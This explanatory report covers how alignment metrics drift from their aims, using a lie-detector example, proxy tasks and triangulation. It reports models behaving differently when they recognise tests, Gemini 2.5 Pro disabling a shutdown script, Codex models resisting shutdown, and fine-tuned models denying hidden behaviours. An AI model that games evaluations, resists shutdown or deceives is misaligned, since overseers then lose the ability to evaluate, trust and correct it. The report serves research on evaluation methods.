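# Keeping research metrics answerable to the original alignment aim

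## What it means for a metric to answer to an aim

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. Its aims tend to be broad, such as building a language model that does not deceive the people who rely on it. Research groups must narrow an aim that broad before they can work on it, so they build tests that produce a score and then try to improve the score. Scores make progress visible and let groups compare their methods, but a group can improve its score without getting closer to its original aim.

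In this report, an aim is what researchers ultimately want to establish or bring about, described without mentioning any particular score. A metric is the score that a project reports or tries to improve, together with the task and scoring rule that produce it. Drift is a gradual change by which work on a metric stops being informative about the aim. It doesn't require bad faith, and it often happens without anyone deciding on it. Drift is related to Goodhart's law, the general warning that a measure gets worse once people use it as a target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the law with an academic department that counts papers and ends up with more papers and worse research.

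### Why alignment aims need indirect measurement

Some properties of a model can be measured directly, such as how many textbook questions it answers correctly. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) call such a property a criterion, and an abstract one, such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness, a construct. Alignment aims are nearly always about constructs, such as honesty, which a tester has to infer from the model's replies.

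A tester has to infer a lot to get from a model's output to a finding of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A false statement is not enough, because the model may be mistaken or repeating a response it learned in training. The tester has to make claims about the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, consider such claims difficult at best, and allow that for current language models there may be no fact that settles them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), an analysis of deception benchmarks, identifies the same difficulty, because a tester can compare an output with the truth, but strategic deception also calls for evidence of a goal.

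A further problem for alignment researchers, unlike most social scientists, is that they have hardly seen the cases they fear most. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note that the field lacks examples of highly capable misaligned models, so tests on existing models have to stand in for a situation no one has data on.

### Four levels and the steps between them

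Political scientists have long had to measure things like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a scheme that Robert Adcock and David Collier developed for political science in 2001 to the evaluation of generative AI. The scheme has four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition drawn from that range, including how the concept appears in what a researcher can observe. The measurement instrument consists of the procedures and materials that produce values, such as classifiers, annotator instructions, scoring rules and aggregation methods. The measurements are the values themselves.

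Four processes link the levels. Wallach and colleagues illustrate them with the example of a team that wants to know how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups.

Systematization is the step from the background concept to the definition. The team first chooses which groups to consider, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then looks in linguistics and social psychology for the forms that demeaning text takes, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease. For each form, it defines an indicator, the number of times the form occurs in one output, and it defines the output's score as the sum of these counts. At this stage, the team has not yet decided who will do the counting.

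Choosing annotators is part of operationalization, the step that turns a defined concept into a concrete procedure for producing a score. Sociolinguists know the language patterns, members of the groups concerned know how such text affects people like them, and crowdworkers cost less but need more training. The team has to choose among these annotators, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run pilots to find out where annotators disagree.

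Application means using the procedure on actual data, which involves an easily overlooked choice of what data to sample. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, write every measurement task as a sentence with four blanks, "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]." If a team wants to know how common stereotyping is in ordinary use but samples sessions in which testers were trying to provoke it, the estimate will be far too high, even with an excellent definition of stereotyping and careful annotators.

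In interrogation, the team checks whether the resulting values mean what it takes them to mean. If they do not, it may revise an earlier level.

These distinctions separate the conceptual question of whether a definition captures what we care about from the procedural question of whether the instrument measures what was defined. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks whose crowdworkers had to rely on their own idea of a stereotype. Those workers might disagree about whether a factually true generalization counts, and people who later use the score can't tell which meaning was applied. A written definition also lets people who couldn't audit a classifier, such as members of the groups concerned, join the argument about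 the concept.

In practice the two arguments overlap, because cost and feasibility lead teams to revise their definitions, as Wallach and colleagues acknowledge. Their position paper argues from cases and does not test whether teams that use the scheme build better metrics. Chouldechova and colleagues concede a larger gap in their version of the scheme, which doesn't help teams decide what to measure or what to do with the result. This omission is serious for alignment work because the aim sits above all four levels.

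### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the concept it is said to measure. The term comes from 1950s psychology. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that psychologists need it whenever they have no criterion they accept as fully adequate. An employer who uses a block-stacking test to predict job performance can compare scores with performance, but a psychologist who says a test measures anxiety has nothing so simple to compare it with.

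Cronbach and Meehl describe an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating needs no further justification. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition, so the psychologist collects more evidence. The test correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and hardly at all with social class or career goals. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make the ambition explanation hard to defend.

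Validity therefore belongs to an inference from a score, and only loosely to the test. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The same high score is decent evidence that a model can answer such questions, but much weaker evidence that it can reason in general. The further a claim is from what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

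That evidence comes in several kinds, and Wallach and colleagues recommend drawing on all but the last of these, which Salaudeen and colleagues add:

- Face validity is whether the definition and the procedure look reasonable to the people who inspect them.
- Content validity is whether the test covers the important parts of the concept and leaves out what does not belong to it.
- Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same concept.
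- Discriminant validity is lower agreement between measures of different concepts than between measures of the same one.
- Hypothesis validity is whether the scores bear out things that researchers already know about the concept.
- Predictive validity is whether the scores forecast something outside the test that ought to go with the concept.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens to people and to research because the measure is in use.
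- External validity is whether the result holds in settings other than the one tested.

About half of benchmark papers give evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The experts found a definition of what was being measured in 78.2% of the papers and some evidence of construct validity in 53.4%. Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned a disputed concept, and the paper identifies alignment benchmarks, which use terms such as "harmlessness", as frequent cases. These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. But the review used a lenient standard, accepting even an author's remark about better capturing users' intentions as evidence, and nearly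 half the papers still provided none.

### A lie detector and its score

In this invented example, a safety team at an AI company wants to know whether a lie detector would catch a model that deceives strategically. The detector is a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether the reply it is writing is a lie. To test the probe, the team collects 2,000 replies, half honest and half lies.

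*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes the labelling rule used in Liars' Bench, a public dataset. A user asks whether a statement is true. The system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the conversation, is either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply is labelled a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it judges correctly at other times.

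The team reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest replies that it lets pass. Guessing gives 0.5. The first version of the detector scores 0.80, and six months later the current one scores 0.95.

| Level | What the team has there |
|---|---|
| Aim, above the four levels | To know whether the detector would catch a model that deceives strategically |
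| Background concept | Everything people mean by deception: lies, bluffs, half-truths, flattery, feigned incompetence |
| Systematized concept | A lie is a wrong answer, under orders to deceive, about something the model otherwise gets right; a good detector separates lies from honest replies |
| Measurement instrument | The 2,000 replies, the code that labels them, the detector's cut-off for calling a reply a lie, the formula for balanced accuracy |
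| Measurement | 0.80, then 0.95 |

The labels in the instrument are measurements too, even though they look like plain facts. The team infers a lie from a prompt and a wrong answer rather than observing it, so the whole scheme also applies to the word "lie". Wallach and colleagues make this point against researchers who think that a labelled dataset settles validity: a label may be in common use without having been validated.

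A score can stop informing the aim at the step from the background concept to the definition. Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of animals. An opossum that plays dead creates a false belief by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Only the bluff is strategic deception. A model that gives a wrong answer because its prompt told it to may be doing neither, and may be closer to an actor following a script. Smith and colleagues looked at a test in which the prompt cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guard concealing a security breach from the President. The model's reply described the guard's posture and voice, which suggests that it treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

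A detector might therefore do well on instructed lies and badly on others, and Cooney and colleagues found a case like this. They fine-tuned two closely related language models into 13 versions, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. One version, for instance, treated every user as a woman and claimed to know nothing of the user's gender. A widely used type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies but 0.52, close to chance, on the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because the probe also did poorly on the gender task when a prompt produced the behaviour. A team that knew only the 0.85 figure would have badly overestimated how well the probe detects a related kind of lie, and even these models are still quite different from the strategic deceivers that people worry about.

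The score can also fail to reflect the aim because the test doesn't measure the property as defined. In the invented test set, every lie follows a prompt that orders deception, and every honest reply follows a prompt that requests the truth. A detector that responded only to the difference between the prompts would get a perfect score. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in published detectors. The researchers had models play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, and measured how well each detector ranked true replies above false ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One detector scored 0.862 when the true replies came under a neutral prompt and the false ones under the character's prompt, but 0.438 when both came under the character's prompt. Another detector, whose training data had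 paired honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, barely changed, going from 0.906 to 0.901.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a model playing a flat-earther as lying. Whether that fits the concept of lying is disputable, and their result partly depends on it. In another of their tests, which involves no characters, the correct answer to a question breaks a formatting instruction ("give your answer in square brackets") and the wrong answer follows it. All but one of the earlier detectors did worse than chance on this test, including the one that had previously held steady. They had been tracking obedience to some degree, and obedience and truth go together in most training data.

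Keeping the arguments about concept and procedure separate is useful in practice because the two faults need different repairs. The team can fix its instrument by putting honest and lying replies under the same prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, and the resulting detector scored 0.976 on the same-prompt test. Instructed lies would still not be strategic deception, so to fix the conceptual fault the team has to change its definition or claim less.

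Both faults were there on the first day, when the score was 0.80 and nobody relied on it much. Drift sets in as the team tries a few variants of the detector each week and keeps the one with the highest score. If sensitivity to the prompt raises the score, this selection favours it every time. After six months the team may have a detector that is excellent at distinguishing prompts, even though nobody proposed to give up on detecting strategic deception.

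### When a metric is answerable

A metric is answerable to an aim when someone could show that the metric no longer bears on the aim, and the project would change as a result. The metric is not answerable if no one would accept any result as evidence against it, or if the project finds such evidence and doesn't change.

A metric for strategic deception can meet this demand even though Smith and colleagues doubt whether researchers have any examples that they can label with confidence. Cronbach and Meehl show how with the example of a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, for which the psychologists Thurstone and Chave compared the scores of church members with those of people who did not attend. Thurstone and Chave did not treat attendance as the attitude itself, but similar scores in the two groups would have cast doubt on the questionnaire. The invented team can run the same kind of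 check without a single confirmed strategic deceiver. It can say in advance that if the detector drops to near chance once the prompts match, the 0.95 no longer counts as evidence about deception. Failing such a check counts against a metric, but a metric that passes may still be wrong about the case that matters.

The project could then rebuild the test set, abandon the metric, or keep the metric and narrow the claim, and the choice is a matter of judgement. Salaudeen and colleagues regard narrowing the claim as an underused option. A score too weak to support a claim about strategic deception can still be good evidence about instructed lies on factual questions.

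Researchers have proposed six practices that make people more likely to notice the problem and act on it. Before choosing a metric, a team can write down the target question, which is derived from the aim and which the metric should help answer. It can triangulate by measuring the same thing in several ways whose errors have different sources. It can check that the metric agrees with measures of the same concept and differs from measures of other concepts. It can test the metric on planted cases, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known property, and compare the score with the truth. It can red-team the metric by searching for cases in which the score does not reflect the aim. Finally, it can revisit the concept on dates set in advance to check whether the definition still fits the aim.

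## Writing down the target question before choosing the metric

The team in the lie-detector example never wrote down what it wanted to learn from its score. When the score reached 0.95, the team could compare it with the earlier 0.80 but not with a written aim. The first of the six practices is to write down the target question before choosing a metric.

The order matters because a group that already has a benchmark can easily start to describe its aim as whatever the benchmark measures. If it writes down its target question at that point, the question will match the metric only because the metric shaped it.

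### What the statement contains

A useful statement of the target question has five parts: the aim, the claim a good score would support, the cases the concept excludes, the decision that depends on the answer, and the observations that would show the metric has failed.

The aim mentions no score. If a team writes its aim as doing well on a deception benchmark, and the benchmark turns out to be flawed, the team has no way to describe what the flaw caused it to miss.

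The claim is the sentence the team hopes to publish if the score is good, including the kinds of models and situations it covers. Validity is a property of an inference drawn from a score, so nobody can check whether a metric is valid until someone has written out that inference.

Exclusions matter because people who agree on the clear cases of a concept often disagree about borderline ones. In the talk *In Defense of Curiosity*, given to researchers who study how models work internally, Bau (2025) asks whether a model is lying when it has a hidden objective or censors a topic. If a team leaves such cases undecided, annotators may disagree about whether a refusal is a lie, and a new version of the detector may score higher just by flagging refusals.

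Orgad, Barez and colleagues give a helpful definition for the decision in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They count something as an action only if people do it because of a finding and would not have done it otherwise. By that standard, a team doesn't need a score if it would do the same thing whether the score was high or low. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to identify who will act, since an engineer fixing a fault needs different information from a regulator enforcing a rule. The vaguest papers on their scale suggest only that the work "could inform safety research". Even at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability research actionable, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them not actionable enough.

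The team has to write the signs of failure before it sees any results, because afterwards it can find an explanation for almost anything.

### A bad statement and a better one

A bad statement for the lie detector might be: "Our goal is a robust lie detector that helps keep advanced AI honest. We will track progress by balanced accuracy on our test set." The team could have worked under this statement for all six months without noticing a conflict, because it excludes nothing, no decision depends on it, and any rise in the score counts as progress. If the detector later fell to chance on matched prompts, the team could still call it robust on the original test set.

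Here is a better one, with thresholds that the invented team has chosen for itself:

| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Aim | To know whether the detector would catch a model that deceives strategically |
| Claim | In the models we tested, the detector can tell when a model denies something it knows, even if no prompt told it to lie. We make no claim about more capable models. |
| Exclusions | Honest mistakes, fiction and role-play, refusals, and hidden goals that lead to no false statement |
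| Decision | Whether staff may stop reading a random sample of our AI agents' transcripts and read only the replies that the detector flags |
| Signs of failure | Balanced accuracy below 0.70 when lies and honest replies follow identical prompts, or below 0.70 on models that researchers have trained to conceal something, or frequent alarms when a model is openly writing fiction |

This statement is useful before anyone collects replies because it makes the gap between the data and the claim hard to overlook. The original test set contained only lies that the model was instructed to tell, whereas the claim is about lies it tells without being instructed to. The team can collect different data or narrow its claim.

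The decision exposes a separate problem with balanced accuracy. Suppose the detector flags 95% of lies and passes 95% of honest replies, for a score of 0.95, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 95 of the 100 lies and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest replies, so about 98% of its alarms are false. Staff may be happy to read 5,090 replies to find 95 lies, but they would not want every alarm to shut down an agent automatically. For the decision in the table, the team should report what share of lies the detector catches when it raises only as many alarms as staff can read, a figure the bad statement gave the team no reason to ask for.

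The probe that Cooney and colleagues tested would also have shown the signs of failure on the models with concealed behaviours, so the team would have had to stop treating the probe's good score on prompted lies as evidence for the claim. Even a detector that passed would not fully meet the team's aim, but the team would have a written record of the remaining gap.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

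Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies how models work internally, plans its research around a similar record. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, describes three levels. The theory of change is an account of how the work could help bring about a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The North Star is an intermediate goal that matters to that account. The proxy task is an objective task that researchers can attempt on today's models to track progress towards the North Star. The team needs proxy tasks because its North Stars usually concern future models, which nobody can study yet.

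The post includes several worked examples:

| Theory of change | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate how aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently when someone tests them | Suppress test-aware behaviour in a current model |
| Catch an AI that is scheming against people | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Give a model a known goal and have researchers who don't know the goal try to extract it |
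| Catch an AI that is scheming against people | Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies that arise naturally, such as a model's denial that it faked some tests |
| Improve how developers fine-tune models | Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from the data | Train on data where every example contains such a cue, and stop the model learning the cue without changing the data |

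The first row comes from a case at Anthropic. On the company's alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% result would have met a written goal of lowering the rate, but a team trying to find out how aligned the model was could no longer rely on the tests.

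Jack Lindsey, whose team did this work, was careful about which number to improve. As Google DeepMind describes the approach, researchers can tune the subtraction until the model stops treating the situation as a test, but they should not tune it to produce more misaligned behaviour, because the resulting rate would no longer be a finding about the model. A target statement is a good place to record which numbers a team may and may not optimize.

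Google DeepMind chose the word "proxy" to remind researchers that the task is not the goal. It prefers "proxy task" and "North Star" to the more common "downstream task" because an objective task can confirm that an insight is true without making it important. Nanda makes the same distinction between true and useful insights in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared. The proxy task helps researchers check whether an insight is true, and the North Star is meant to keep the work useful.

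To choose a proxy task, researchers imagine that they have succeeded at it and ask whether they would be more confident that they had made progress towards the North Star. If not, they need a different task. Google DeepMind's example of a misleading success is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. Nanda's team learned the value of such a question in 2024, when it spent months improving a score for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into recognizable parts, without knowing what a better score would mean.

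The test depends on what the task's designers can imagine, and they will tend to picture success coming about in the way they intended. The lie-detector team would picture a detector that notices lying, but it would learn more by also imagining one that reaches the same 0.95 by reacting only to the prompt. Sometimes no available task passes. Google DeepMind has doubts about its own proxy task for detecting deception, because researchers would first have to find natural examples and show that these are at least close to deception. It considers it reasonable to postpone studying lie detection until better examples exist.

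The proxy task can change more freely than the goals above it. The theory of change usually stays the same throughout a project because it explains why the team thinks the project is worthwhile. Researchers may refine the North Star, and they should adjust or replace the proxy task when it no longer tracks the North Star. In the fine-tuning project from the table, the researchers went through several datasets and failed methods but kept the theory of change and the basic task. A better task brings the work closer to its goal, but if researchers rewrite the goal to suit a task they already do well on, they drift from their original aim and lose the written goal that would have shown the drift.

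### Whether a written target prevents drift

The case for writing down the target question first rests on three premises: teams don't notice drift when they have no fixed reference, a written statement gives them one, and they consult it.

Drift goes unnoticed in the most dangerous cases, but not in all of them. A surprising result can raise questions even without a written target question, as the 0% did at Anthropic, but a slow climb from 0.80 to 0.95 surprises nobody because everyone was hoping for it. Having the aim in mind is not enough either. Nanda's team used to pursue the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks in the hope that this would help AGI go well, but it now reports that in practice it mostly pursued deep understanding for its own sake.

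A written statement is a fixed reference only if its meaning stays fixed. A team can reinterpret a vague statement to fit whatever it is measuring, and even a fairly specific goal leaves some room for this. Richard Ngo, a former alignment and governance researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, noted in the comments on the post that "stop models acting differently when tested" could be one step towards fixing misaligned models, but that work on it could also drift towards collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Both projects fit the same North Star. A statement with two aims has a similar weakness, because a team can claim success on whichever goes better. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh wants researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

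The remedy is to write down claims that could turn out to be false. Stating what the target excludes and what would indicate failure restricts later interpretations far more than defining the target does.

The weakest premise is that people will consult the written target question. Researchers see the score every day and might not open the planning document again until they write the paper. Google DeepMind tells them to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from what they care about. This is good advice, but they have to remember it while the score is going up. The reviewer in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, who broadly supports the approach, warns that Goodhart's law still applies to the proxy task, and writing down the North Star does nothing to reduce the pressure to optimize the proxy.

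A team can rely less on memory by running the matched-prompt test automatically whenever it reports a new score, so that the sign of failure appears next to the 0.95. It can also give the statement to whoever makes the decision, such as the manager who wants to stop random transcript checks. That person has a reason to read it and less of a stake in the detector.

Google DeepMind's evidence for its approach is its own experience. For example, when team members went through training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro, they found the work much less productive before they had a North Star in mind. The team did not compare projects that had a written target with similar ones that didn't. In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and analyses before seeing the data. Studies of this practice come closer to testing whether people keep to what they wrote.

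### When the first definition is wrong

Researchers know the least about their subject early in a project. If they write down a definition then and treat it as binding, they may spend months accurately measuring the wrong concept.

In one investigation, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next one. The model could disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. A team that had defined disabling the script as misalignment could have measured how often it happened and tried to reduce that rate. Google DeepMind instead asked whether the behaviour was really misaligned or had a harmless explanation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the prompt made clear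 that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation may not apply to every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

Google DeepMind also had a written target here, but it was a question that had more than one possible answer and left the disputed concept open. That is a good reason to write a target question instead of only a definition.

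Teams will sometimes need to change their definitions. The lie-detector team might come to think that some role-play should count as deception. It can then keep the old statement, date the new one, and give a reason for the change that would be just as good if the score had moved the other way. "Our detector does better on these cases" would not be such a reason. People are reluctant to reopen a document that everyone has agreed on, so some rigidity will remain, though a scheduled review gives them an occasion to reopen it. An unwritten concept can also be mistaken, and it is harder for outsiders to correct.

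### Discoveries that nobody could have planned

Ngo objected mainly to the demand for a theory of change. He argued that such reasoning steers people away from important scientific work, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, identifying a theory of change in advance is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before they had their theories, trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world while considering only plans that would work within ten years. Google DeepMind wants its research to pay off within roughly the same period.

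Bau makes a similar case with Galileo. Venetian glassmakers made spectacle lenses, and Galileo used Venetian glass to improve a Dutch spyglass. The result impressed the Venetian Senate because it revealed distant ships hours earlier. Then he pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. When a reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, Bau agreed and added to the essay that Copernicus had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth orbits the Sun, and that Galileo found the idea compelling.

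Galileo could not have written a theory of change or predicted Jupiter's moons, but he could have written down a question. His example is therefore a much stronger objection to requiring researchers to foresee the benefits of their work than to asking them what they want to know. Famous discoveries are also a poor sample because they leave out the curious people who found nothing.

Google DeepMind concedes that undirected work may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to pursue it. Its argument is about what the next researcher to choose a project should work on. It thinks the field already has too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it, though it admits that this is hard to measure. Rohin Shah, whom the team thanks for influencing its views, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental approaches. Another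 commenter observed that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. Ngo and Shah disagree mainly about whether incremental work can be relied on to reduce the risk from AI, which a planning document can't resolve.

Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Google DeepMind's own post. A project that Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character. They arrived at objective tasks, such as testing whether strengthening the pattern makes a model harder to manipulate, only after finding it. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have made no progress if the researchers had started by looking for proxy tasks.

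But those researchers had no score to improve while exploring, so they had no metric that could drift. A team needs its statement before it chooses a metric, which may be well after it starts the research. Choosing late carries a risk, because researchers who have already seen their results can choose a test they expect to pass. Google DeepMind allows exploratory projects to pick a proxy task that fits insights they already have. The post asks them to validate an insight by its effect on something outside their own theory, such as how often a model resorts to blackmail, which makes an easy pass less likely but doesn't rule it out.

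One commenter suggested that researchers could go without a proxy task if they can explain why their goal makes one hard to find and why the work is worth continuing anyway. Someone replied that this was a reasonable but demanding standard. To meet it, researchers would have to write down what they are trying to learn and why they can't measure it yet, and those two points make up most of a target statement.

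## Measuring the same aim in several independent ways

Even after a team has written down its target question, any measure it chooses may have faults it doesn't know about. Triangulation guards against these faults by combining measures whose errors have different sources. The name comes from surveying, where surveyors locate a distant point by sighting it from two known positions.

Social scientists used this approach long before they had a theory of it. Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, describe how the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois estimated household incomes in Philadelphia in the 1890s. He had no written accounts, so he used what families said they earned, the usual pay for their occupations, their estimates of lost working time, and the look of the home. He distrusted all four sources and based each estimate on at least three of them.

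In the 1950s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every procedure is an imperfect measure of something beyond it, so researchers should use several procedures with different imperfections. His view, multiple operationism, was an alternative to the view of some scientists at the time that a concept is nothing more than the procedure used to measure it. On that view, two anxiety tests measure two different things, and neither can correct the other. In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended Campbell's idea from measurement to science in general. He called a result robust if people can reach it in several independent ways, and warned that robustness can be an illusion when those ways share an assumption nobody has noticed.

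Triangulation requires different kinds of measurement, so repeating the same one doesn't count. If the lie-detector team runs its test ten times with different random samples of replies, it learns how much the score varies by chance, but every run contains the same difference between honest and deceptive prompts. Averaging many similar benchmarks has the same limitation. Ten multiple-choice tests of honesty give a good estimate of how a model answers that kind of question, but they may not show how honest it is in other settings.

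### Why the errors have to be independent

Suppose a team averages the scores from k measures of the same property. Each score is the true value plus an error, every error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation r.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are k variances of s² each, and k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different measures, each with covariance r·s². Dividing the sum of the errors by k divides its variance by k², so the average has error variance

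s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The same expression can be written as r·s² + (1 − r)s²/k. The first term is the error the measures share, and it stays the same as the team adds measures. The second term comes from errors private to each measure, and it shrinks as measures are added because those errors tend to cancel. If r is zero or above, the variance of the average therefore never falls below r·s².

With five measures and independent errors, the variance falls to 0.2s². If the errors correlate at 0.5, it falls only to 0.6s².

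| Number of measures | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50s² | 0.75s² | 0.95s² |
| 5 | 0.20s² | 0.60s² | 0.92s² |
| 20 | 0.05s² | 0.525s² | 0.905s² |

Two measures with independent errors do better than twenty whose errors correlate at 0.5.

Independent measures of the same property should have unrelated errors. If the measures are good, their scores will still be correlated because they all respond to that property. This makes independence hard to check, since a team can calculate errors only where it knows the true value. Elsewhere, it has to argue for independence from how each measure works.

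The formula also ignores shared bias and assumes that the measures are equally good. If every measure overstates honesty by the same amount for every model, the average does too, and no variance reveals it. If a team has one measure with error variance s² and adds an independent one with variance 4s², the plain average has variance 1.25s², which is worse than the first measure alone. The team could give the noisier measure less weight, but only if it knew which one that was.

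### How alignment measures come to share errors

A shared judge model is probably the easiest source of common error to overlook. Many alignment metrics use a language model to grade transcripts. If a judge model scores a confident tone as honesty, every metric that uses it will have the same error.

Using the same prompts has a similar effect. If the team tested five detectors on its original 2,000 replies, all five could be responding to the difference between the prompts, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they detect lying.

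Different tests can also share the same conditions. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark that covers 28 professional scenarios, compares nine frontier models with and without an inducement to deceive. All nine deceived more with the inducement, but some that had looked comparatively honest under neutral conditions changed so much that the ranking of models reversed. Several tests run under neutral conditions could therefore all rank the same model as most honest and be wrong about a setting that rewards deception.

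Researchers may also share an assumption about the concept they are measuring. *From Hallucination to Scheming* finds that most deception benchmarks focus on fabricated statements far more than on omissions or misleading framing. Ten such benchmarks can all give a good score to a model that never states a falsehood but regularly leaves out what the user most needs to know.

Sometimes two scores agree partly because the same answers go into both. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 language models puzzles about who can contact whom through a chain of people. Some chains were complete, and others had one link missing. An "intention" score measured whether a model did better on complete chains than on broken ones. A "behaviour" score measured how often it got a long broken chain wrong but answered a shorter follow-up question about the same gap correctly. Across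 models the two scores had a rank correlation above 0.69, which Wu and colleagues interpret as evidence that the models were deceiving and not just making errors.

When a model wrongly says "yes" to a long broken chain but gets the follow-up right, its behaviour score rises. The same wrong answer also pushes its intention score towards fabrication, so some correlation between the scores is built in. A model that assumes long chains are complete because it has lost track of them could score high on both. The scores can move separately, since a prompt hinting that a path existed changed the intention score but barely affected the behaviour score. Still, their agreement would be stronger evidence if the second score had come from a different task.

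*From Hallucination to Scheming* lists four distinct approaches to measuring strategic deception. Researchers can vary the model's incentive to deceive, read its written reasoning for plans to mislead, compare its stated intentions with its later actions, or use its internal activity to compare what it represents as true with what it says. Each approach has a different weakness. The model may treat the incentive as an invitation to role-play, omit the plan from its written reasoning, or abandon a stated intention out of confusion, and a probe of its internal activity may respond to the prompt instead of deception. All four could still share an error if the model recognizes that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and behaves well throughout.

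A team can choose a next measure that could rule out the most plausible explanation of its current score that has nothing to do with the aim. In the lie-detector example, the detector may be responding to an instruction to deceive. A sixth set of instructed lies couldn't rule this out, so the next test should contain lies that no prompt ordered, such as answers that became false when the researchers added an incentive. If the detector does well there too, the instruction can't be the explanation.

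### Fifteen teams, five hypotheses

The best demonstration of how much a result can depend on one operationalization comes from psychology. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, had 15 research teams design studies of the same five questions:

- Do people admit to having automatic negative associations with stereotyped groups?
- Does an extreme first offer make a negotiator less trusted?
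- Do people think better of someone who keeps working without needing the money?
- Do people object to performance-enhancing drugs more because a sports league bans them or because the law does?
- Are people who judge actions by moral rules happier than those who judge by consequences?

One then-unpublished study had supported a particular answer to each question. The teams designing new studies received the questions without the predicted answers and did not see one another's designs. Their designs and the original materials made 64 sets in total, up to 13 for each question. About 7,500 people in the United States took part online. The organizers randomly assigned each person to one version of each study, so differences between versions could not be due to different kinds of participants. They then repeated the whole exercise with another 7,500 people from a different survey provider.

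Different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions for four of the five questions, and for three of the five in the repeat. The narrowest spread of results for any question ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations, so even there the direction of the effect depended on which team's materials participants saw. In the first round, chance could account for only 1% to 24% of the variation between versions, depending on the question.

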